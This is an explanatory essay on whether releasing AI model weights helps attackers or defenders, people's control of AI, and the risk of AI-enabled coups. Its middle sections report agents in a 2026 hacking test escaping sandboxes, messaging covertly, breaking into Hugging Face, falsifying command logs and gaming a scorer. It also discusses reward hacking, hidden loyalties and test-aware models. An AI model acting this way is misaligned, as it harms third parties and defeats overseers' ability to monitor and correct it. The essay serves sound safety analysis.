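Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides seldom find the same ones. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defenders, who leave the attacker fewer to use. But if there are 100 flaws and each side finds 90, the attacker still has as many to use as when each side found 10, and one may be enough for a break-in. Some attacks need several. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows.

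Altman's majority has the best chance in this kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone who wants the flaws repaired as one defender, because a flaw that a single volunteer reports can be repaired for all the program's users. Criminals have more reason to keep their discoveries to themselves. Because both sides can run the same open model, they might also find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours the defender.

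They were unsure of the short-term effect of automated tools, but thought defenders would clearly benefit if the tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. That condition is hard to meet, since AI also helps people write more software, which brings new flaws.

### Why software is easier to defend than bodies

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, several researchers argued for full publication by comparing it with computer security, where experts usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why this works for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it helps them less than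 it seems to.

Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no simple, fully effective fix short of replacing the whole system.

Defending against biological attacks is harder still, because vaccines can't be developed and distributed as quickly as software updates, and a virus can spread in the meantime. Scientists have never produced an effective vaccine against HIV. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, first reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

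A defender with a better AI model may not be able to make up for this. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave the example of a very capable model for predicting protein structures, which might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a weaker model. Even if the model did suggest a cure, people would have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and giving more people access to the model would not speed up most of that work.

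Even so, biological attacks aren't easy. Novices with AI struggled with the laboratory work in the 2025 trial, and an attacker could fail for many other reasons. But if an attack succeeded, wide access to AI would protect people much less than it could against a software flaw.

### Patches that nobody writes or installs

Even in software, defenders still have to fix a flaw after they find it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

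That is a 14% repair rate, though many patches were still on the way. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula counts every flaw the defenders find as repaired. If each side found 90 of 100 flaws but the defenders had repaired only 14% of theirs, the attacker could still use about 79, instead of the 9 given by the formula.

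Once a patch exists, people have to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which use old software and spend little on security. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

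Many of these businesses have avoided attack because skilled hackers are scarce. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will end this protection by making each attack cheaper and by finding ways to exploit flaws sooner. A powerful open model would not help much at a business that doesn't install free updates. Small organisations with little money for security often provide essential services, so some of the least protected targets are among those where an attack could do the most harm.

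Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they need reliable tools, while an attacker can use one that often fails and keep trying. Bengio and colleagues note that organizations such as hospitals and power companies need that reliability, but nobody has standard methods for checking the quality of AI security tools.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side. It reports on live contests in which AI agents attacked other systems and defended their own. When the defenders had to keep their services running, as a real company must, there was no statistically significant difference between the success of attack and defence. The paper calls this near-parity, but a small number of contests can easily miss a real difference. The contests also leave out the businesses that Murphy and Stone worry about, which hardly defend themselves.

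*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. This fits the slow patching that Anthropic reported, and it does not rule out defenders gaining the advantage later.

### Hugging Face and the blocked analysis

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where Mistral and many others publish their model weights. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and work out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish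 an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's.

So Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company used it to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days, without having to send any of the passwords or keys in the log to an outside company.

Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, concluded that "secrecy is not the answer" and that all defenders needed powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. In its own report, the company was more cautious, advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run privately before an attack but adding that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

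The case is good evidence that the filters on hosted models can obstruct honest defenders in an emergency, and that defenders can get around this by using an open model. It is much weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Despite CNA's headline, Hugging Face does not credit GLM-5.2 with stopping the agents. The company used the model to study an intrusion it had already detected, so without the model it would probably have lost days, which is serious but not catastrophic. It also had the staff and hardware to run a large model, which many users lack, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

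Attackers were also interested in GLM-5.2. Three weeks before Hugging Face's report, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described hackers on online forums sharing ways around the model's restrictions. A fair comparison would require counting how often each side succeeds because of the model, but criminals do not report their successes.

### Using the interval to prepare

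If open models will eventually match today's closed ones, people can use the time until then to strengthen their defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

The interval exists because the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first, which Pilz and colleagues call the *performance effect*, and others reach them later as the cost falls, which they call the *access effect*. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Releasing a model's weights ends the interval at once, because others can then use the model without training their own.

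Toner, a former OpenAI director, argues that permanent controls meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists would become more intrusive and less effective as dangerous abilities became cheaper. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She does support limited delays, because they give people time to prepare.

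Suppose that by 1 January a closed model can find a new class of software flaws and guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. An open model can do both by 1 May, a four-month lag that is within the range testers measured in 2026. Programmers use the closed model to find the flaws, then write and distribute patches in six weeks, finishing by mid-February, well before the open model appears. But a hospital that updates its computers once a year, in December, remains exposed for about seven months after the open release.

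Preparing a defence against the virus takes a year because the government must stock protective equipment and build factories that can quickly produce a new vaccine. If the government starts on 1 January, the defence will be ready eight months after the open model appears. Forecasting the danger and starting four months earlier could reduce that gap to four months. If developers also delayed the open release by four months, the gap would close. This assumes that nobody steals the closed model or gets round its safeguards in the meantime.

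These are Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer. Forecasts are especially useful in biology because some defences work against many diseases, so governments can begin work on them before knowing which disease to expect. She mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and improving outbreak detection. She thought, based partly on OpenAI's tests, that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Waiting for a trial to show that novices succeed would use up time needed to build the slowest defences.

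Defenders can also use a closed model to prepare for attacks with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could find software flaws before less capable models can exploit them. This works less well in biotechnology, which they think may strongly favour attackers. It also stops working if the weaker models become good enough that extra ability no longer helps.

Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, particularly if AI advances so quickly that several dangers arrive at once. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She wrote of a lag of "months or years" between closed models and their open equivalents, but if the lag is only a few months, her strategy depends heavily on forecasts. Her argument is about misuse, and she is much less confident that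 people could adapt in this way to AI that escapes human control.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make the broader case for reducing the harm from AI abilities that have already spread. They argue that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI. Preparing is therefore worthwhile even for someone who opposes open releases, since a rival developer or a thief could also make these abilities widely available.

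### Giving vetted defenders early access

A closed developer can make better use of the interval by giving its model to defenders first. Anthropic reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was promoting its own model, but repairs to a browser are easier to check than a model's test score. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended the project in June to about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements.

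| | Early access to a closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can defend with it | Organisations the developer approves | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Who can attack with it | Thieves and dishonest approved users | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Ability | The best available | Usually some months behind |
| Sensitive data | Usually passes through the developer's service | Can stay on the defender's machines |
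| If misuse appears | The developer can end access | Nobody can recall the copies |

Early access is the better choice for widely used software. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, it protects everyone who installs the update, including people who will never use Mythos Preview, and it doesn't have to give attackers the same tool. An open model is more useful to an organisation that has to inspect its own private systems or respond to an unexpected attack.

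Hugging Face's experience shows how early access can fail. Anthropic said in May that it was lifting some safeguards for verified security professionals, but its models still blocked Hugging Face's requests in July. CNA reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack. Developers could approve more organisations in advance, but each addition raises the risk that a criminal gets in or an account is stolen. Developers may also unfairly exclude competitors or small organisations.

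An open developer can also help defenders find flaws before it releases a model. In August, before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai offered to have one of its models scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Such a head start helps only if someone has time to fix the flaws. Companies using Anthropic's security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, were falling behind. Unless Z.ai also pays people to write patches, its scans may mostly add to the flaws those volunteers have yet to fix.

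## Whether openness helps people keep AI under control

An AI model can protect a hospital from hackers only if it does what the hospital wants. If it pursues some other goal and nobody can stop it, people have lost control. Releasing a faulty model's weights lets more people run it, but also lets more people look for the fault.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes breaks into other computers to finish a task. The developer can withdraw and retrain the model if it has kept the weights private, but if thousands of people have downloaded the weights, some will never hear about the fault, others will not care, and nobody can shut down all the copies. Releasing the weights also removes a barrier to escape, because a closed model trying to escape would first have to get its weights past the developer's security.

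Astral Codex Ten argues that open-weight AI can't be permanently aligned, because anyone can retrain a model that behaved well on release. Someone might do this without wanting a dangerous AI, simply to get an agent (a model that takes many actions on its own) that never gives up on a task. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, a 2025 essay, predicts that some people will deliberately give up control of their agents, much as the creator of ChaosGPT in 2023 told an agent to destroy humanity, which it was far too weak to do.

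Much of a model's good behaviour may also come from the instructions and software it runs with, rather than from its weights. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models broke into computer systems during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Someone running a private copy would have to add these safeguards. OpenAI had not used them during the July test either, so keeping a model closed does not guarantee that its developer will turn them on.

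### Whether stronger AI could contain the copies

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks open models would matter little once AI began rapidly improving itself. In his replies to the 2025 essay, he imagined a minor lab releasing a model in 2028 that matched the best closed model of early 2027. By then, he wrote, "an army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the armed forces. They would probably discover anyone who used the open model to build a weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if they missed someone. He said he was not confident in this.

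The essay's author had asked why an AI that terrified its developers in 2027 would not deserve a mention a year later, when the public had something equally capable. Kokotajlo's answer makes sense if what matters is an AI's strength relative to everything around it, but it also requires very fast progress. If AI improves more gradually, closed models will be only somewhat stronger than an open model six months behind them, and may not be able to contain it.

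More importantly, the stronger systems must themselves be under control. Kokotajlo's army would be useless as a guard, and much more dangerous than the open model, if it had goals of its own. Astral Codex Ten points out that the big companies do not "have things under control" for hobbyists to ruin. Closed models are usually ahead, so the first AI that people cannot control will probably be closed. Preventing open releases would not prevent that, though it might prevent later cases.

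### What researchers can learn from weights

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that if AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be able to study it, not only those at a few companies. He writes that "Safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

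Someone who uses a hosted model can study its answers, but normally cannot measure or change the activity inside the network, or compare snapshots from different stages of training. They also cannot be sure that the model hasn't changed since they last tested it. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could silently worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. A researcher who received such answers could have mistaken the effect of the policy for a property of the model.

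Access to a model's weights lets researchers study how training changes it internally. Researchers had found that training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. They could show this in GPT-4o without its weights, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. To find out what had changed inside a model, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a similar pattern of internal activity in versions trained on different bad examples. Removing the pattern found in one version greatly reduced misbehaviour in the others.

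The second study deals with models that can detect tests. A test is of little use if the model behaves well only because it has detected the test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained an open-weight model to write computer code differently during tests. They could then make it behave as it would in ordinary use by adding a pattern to its internal activity, even when there was an obvious sign of a test. The difference in behaviour was harmless and they had trained the model to show it, so the method might not work on a model that had learned to deceive people.

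Developers can run such experiments on their own models, but outsiders can repeat them only if they also have the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues needed more than open weights for their experiments with filtered training data, because they had to train their models from scratch.

None of this required the most capable model. A developer could therefore support a good deal of safety research by releasing small or old models and keeping its best one private. But some faults may appear only in the most capable systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could keep working for a very long time, and a weaker model might have failed before it did anything alarming.

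### Why weights are not like source code

The programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" is only partly true, even of software. It means that someone will spot a mistake if enough people read the code. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used open-source security program, about two years after it entered the published code. But once programmers knew where the flaw was, they could see what was wrong and correct it.

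Nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code. Each weight means almost nothing alone, and researchers can interpret only some of the patterns the weights produce together. They find most faults by running the model and watching what it does, which they can often do through a hosted service. Faults are also harder to fix in a model. Programmers can usually correct a line of code without changing much else, but retraining a model to remove one fault may affect its behaviour elsewhere. Everyone with a copy of the model then has to replace it.

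Konwinski's comparison with aviation has a similar weakness. When investigators find a dangerous fault in an aircraft, regulators can ground every plane of that type until engineers fix it, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model. Outside researchers may well find the model's faults sooner, though that does less good if the copies keep running.

The comparison with open-source code works better for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program meant to keep the model off the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in this kind of software.

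### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the tasks, so some may have been impossible. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to communicate with one another or use the internet.

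But they could obtain software through an internal service called Artifactory, which had internet access. They used it to leave messages for one another and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that people had accidentally made public. They eventually ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

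| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw signs of both, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant they were |
| 26 to 27 June | Took control of Artifactory as administrators | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
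| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, repaired the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off their access |
| 16 to 17 July | Continued their attack on OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
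| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI followed up a new alert, discovered the connection and announced it |

The victim therefore discovered the attack before the developer did. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the incident had affected its data. It learned the truth three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI publicly admitted the attack five days after Hugging Face announced it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

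Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, and locked away the weights. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. But OpenAI had finished these steps only by 25 July, 12 days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems. OpenAI could have switched its agents off earlier but did not know that it needed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had meanwhile read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

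Publishing the weights would probably not have helped much. Outsiders might have noticed that the model was unusually willing to cheat, but they would also have needed its training records to find out why. OpenAI later searched those records and found that, during one training run, agents had increasingly probed and broken into the systems around them and had sometimes been rewarded for it. One agent, which had to recreate some software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. A rule requiring OpenAI to publish the weights of every model it sells would not have applied, because OpenAI never intended to release this one.

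Open publication also helped the agents somewhat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they read the ExploitGym paper and code online and worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving the tasks. Publishing a safety test lets other researchers check it, but it also lets an AI with internet access study it.

### What the outside investigation added

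OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and went ahead anyway.

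OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents could already produce the correct flags. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The motive matters for loss of control because an agent looking only for an answer can stop once it has one, whereas these agents kept going in order to defeat the scorer.

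Some agents learned to make their records show a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though every case they saw was a small experiment. OpenAI reported the same day that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant a different set of logs. Readers know about the discrepancy only because outsiders also examined the evidence.

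The outsiders had much less freedom than they would have had with a downloaded model. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model that did most of the damage. They had agreed to cover only certain dates and questions, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how good OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, although they say that, apart from a few cuts they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that, when drafting, they took into account that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

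The three had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long, so they had to rely on AI for most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A model from another developer would have been a less awkward choice, although it might have had similar faults.

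### Letting outsiders in without publishing the weights

A developer can give a few trusted outsiders much of what they need without giving the model to everyone. The table compares this with the two more familiar kinds of access.

| What an outsider can do | Hosted service | Released weights | Work inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the model's internal activity | Usually not | Yes | If the agreement allows it |
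| See training records and unreleased models | No | Only if the developer also publishes them | Some of them |
| Publish findings without the developer's consent | Usually | Yes | Depends on the agreement |
| Rely on the developer to withdraw a faulty model | Yes, if it acts | No | Yes, if it acts |

In October 2026, Anthropic became the first to carry out the promise that Amodei had made the month before. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to the design of its models. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined secrets but cannot veto its findings about risks, and METR may publicly dispute a removal. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing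 the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. This is close to what the July investigation left out. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that Altman had promised them the same access as employees and that these agreements provide less.

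Critics doubt that such small teams can do enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they have time to examine but miss others. In the July investigation, three people could not read all the records from a single week, which supports his view. A small team can still uncover a serious fault, and its presence may make employees less likely to ignore one.

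The evaluators' independence is also a problem, because developers choose who evaluates them. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer if they have other significant business with it. Public funding, or a regulator that assigned the evaluators, would address these conflicts of interest better than the current voluntary agreements.

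Incident reporting covers problems that evaluators miss or are too late to prevent. In June 2026 another OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the notice to an email address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

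OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but had learned to report sooner, even with partial information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). OpenAI also said it would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

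A legal duty to report might have shortened the last month of the delay, but it would not have shortened the first two, when OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. Kwon agreed that the Australians might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So a reporting law works only if developers also have to monitor their agents, including those they never intend to release. With open-weight models, the duty would have to fall on whoever runs a copy, and the people most likely to lose control of a model may be the least likely to report it.

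### If nobody can align superhuman AI

Some people think it doesn't matter whether development is open or closed. A commenter on the 2025 essay strongly suspected that people will be no more able to align a superhuman AI than to "fly to the moon by flapping our arms", and saw no hope except "a global halt with teeth". If that is right, sharing the research affects only who builds the fatal system, and secrecy can at most delay it. The July attack gives this view some support, because OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded unwanted behaviour in a system well short of superhuman.

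But people could still study those agents, which wrote down their plans in plain language. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that discussed tampering with their records meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the harm. These findings are a reason to doubt that the problem is hopeless at present, but they don't show that the same precautions would work on a superhuman AI. Astral Codex Ten predicts that such an AI would avoid alarming anyone until it was ready to take over. If so, an embedded evaluator and a crowd of outside researchers might both see nothing wrong.

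Openness affects whether governments could enforce a halt. The commenter noted that the largest training runs need large buildings full of expensive processors, which inspectors could find. But researchers had spent only about $4,500 on further training to make a small open model competitive with leading ones at high-school mathematics. If similarly cheap training could one day make a released model dangerous, inspectors would have to watch thousands of ordinary researchers as well as a few data centres. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to oppose releasing the weights of very capable models, even if they don't trust the companies that keep theirs private.

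## Whether closed development lets a few people seize power

An AI that does exactly what its controllers want is still dangerous if they want to rule everyone else. OpenAI's founders feared a single controller in 2015, and within two years they were quarrelling over whether Musk would become one. The argument that closed development makes a seizure of power more likely has three premises:

1. Advanced AI can do the work of the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
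2. Whoever alone controls that AI can therefore take power, and keep it, without their consent.
3. Closed development makes it more likely that one person or a small group will have sole control.

Rulers have often failed because people would not cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament building, but special forces officers refused to take part and the coup collapsed within three days. AI cannot yet replace an army or a civil service, so the argument is about future systems that might.

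### How a small group could use AI to take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers plots by the head of an AI company, a head of state or military officers, and describes three things that would make such a plot easier.

A few people could seize power with a workforce of AI systems that obey their leaders completely. For example, a government might gradually replace soldiers with machines that follow the president's orders. Each replacement might be legal and save lives, but eventually no officer would be left to refuse an order to arrest the opposition.

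AI systems could also have *hidden loyalties*, meaning that they secretly serve one person while appearing to work normally for everyone else. A senior employee of a developer might train a model this way, and it would then serve that employee inside every company and ministry that adopted it. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.

Outsiders might not notice that a model is secretly loyal to someone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to have a narrow loyalty to one politician. Testers who studied only the models' answers never exposed the loyalty unless they already knew whom it served, and even then their scripted tests worked in at most 17% of attempts. Checks of the training data found the planted examples. Publishing training data, as IFM did with K2 Horizon, would therefore help outsiders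 detect secret loyalties more than publishing weights alone, although a dishonest developer could leave out the incriminating examples.

Plotters would also benefit from exclusive access to the strongest AI. A company could keep its best system for internal use and run a huge number of copies to plan the takeover, design weapons and break into computers. The rest of the world might not know the system existed.

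The agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly exceeded their assignment, so AI systems may lack the scruples that stopped the Soviet officers. But those agents were not doing what OpenAI wanted either, and a plotter who relied on similar systems might find them pursuing their own goals.

### Why people rank it with extinction

Past dictators have died, lost wars or lost the support of the people who kept them in power. A ruler whose police and officials were AI systems would need much less human support, and could have those systems obey a chosen successor. If no foreign power were strong enough to intervene, the regime might last indefinitely. Everyone born later would have no chance to choose a better government, which is why some people count permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

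Alexander thought in 2015 that even a world ruled by Google would be much less bad than extinction. That comparison depends partly on how cruel the regime would be and how much someone values freedom compared with survival. It also depends on whether the regime could realistically be permanent, since a fifty-year dictatorship is terrible but people can recover from it.

Even someone who cares only about extinction has reason to worry about coups. A comment on the report by Davidson and colleagues points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not use many people to keep it in check. Misaligned AI could then easily take power for itself.

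### Whether released weights would prevent it

Closed development has not given anyone sole control of advanced AI so far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep their best models private, and none of them was clearly ahead in April. In August 2026, Amodei said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but he did not take this to mean that all but a handful of companies would disappear (Fortune, 2026). Sole control would probably require one developer to pull far ahead, or a government to take over or merge the leading companies.

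If that happened, access to an older open model would not give others the strongest one. Testers in 2026 found a gap of three to eight months between open and closed models, but they compared only released models, and plotters inside a company would use its unreleased ones. Their opponents might still have something nearly as good, unless takeoff was fast.

Access to the same model would not give people equal power either. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 35 processors to run one copy, so a university with 350 processors could run ten copies, while a company with 350,000 could run 10,000. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), Amodei argued that open weights merely shift power to those with the most chips. He exaggerates a little, because many companies can rent out an open model and no single developer can cut off all their customers. But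 owning weights is a poor substitute for owning data centres in a struggle for power, because relative strength matters much more there than in an attack by one terrorist.

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would have the strongest model. He thought the choice between open and closed release was irrelevant to this risk. He was mostly right, since such a government can download the models others release and keep its own private. His preferred remedy, keeping powerful chips away from such governments, would increase the lead of American companies, including his, so it is less reassuring to anyone who also fears an American coup.

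Released weights could even help plotters. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to assist a coup, but a ruler with the weights can train the refusal away. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* adds that once open models are strong at hacking, disrupting important computer systems at a critical moment will take fewer people. Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, so this hacking ability would mainly help a group that already had some armed support.

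According to *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a small group is most likely to seize lasting power in countries that use frontier AI without producing it, because the protections people have in producing countries do not extend there. Open models would make those countries less dependent on American or Chinese companies, but they would also let a local ruler run an obedient model that no foreign developer could switch off.

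| Route to power | What released weights change | What might help more |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler replaces people with obedient AI | Little, and the ruler can train away refusals | Laws and tests requiring official AI to refuse illegal orders |
| Someone plants a hidden loyalty | Researchers can search inside the model, but may miss it | Access to the training data and records of every change |
| A developer keeps the strongest AI to itself | Opponents get an older model and can run fewer copies | Rivals of similar strength and supervision of internal use |

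### Other ways to divide the power

The most obvious alternative is to have several closed developers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that each would have the expertise to recognise a rival's misconduct and a reason to expose it. It adds that competition would push them to sell their best systems, giving the rest of the world more power than if one company kept them. The research organisation Forethought published both this paper and the report on coups, so the two are not independent support for the argument.

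Competition may not last if training becomes expensive enough. Forethought argues that there is room for a second developer as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. If training cost $100 billion and revenue were $250 billion, two companies could split the revenue evenly and each make a profit of $25 billion. If revenue were only $150 billion, each would lose $25 billion, and one would probably drop out.

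A government could also require the leading developer to sell cheap hosted access to models nearly as good as its best. This would let others use current abilities without giving anyone a copy of the models to misuse, and it would reduce the advantage of exclusive access. But a developer that had decided to seize power could cut everyone off.

Sharing weights with a few rivals would be harder to undo. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation (computation adjusted for improvements in training methods) as its best one. Rivals would be about a year behind if effective computation grew tenfold every year, but only a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month, so the rule would still work fairly well when progress was fast. But more companies would hold dangerous weights, which would give thieves more places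 to steal them from.

Konwinski wants a publicly and privately funded research commons, where scientists from many institutions could work on advanced models without joining a closed laboratory, but expects even a well-funded one to have less money than the largest companies. The commons could train people to recognise a hidden loyalty or a dangerous concentration of power, but it probably could not stop a company that was already far ahead.

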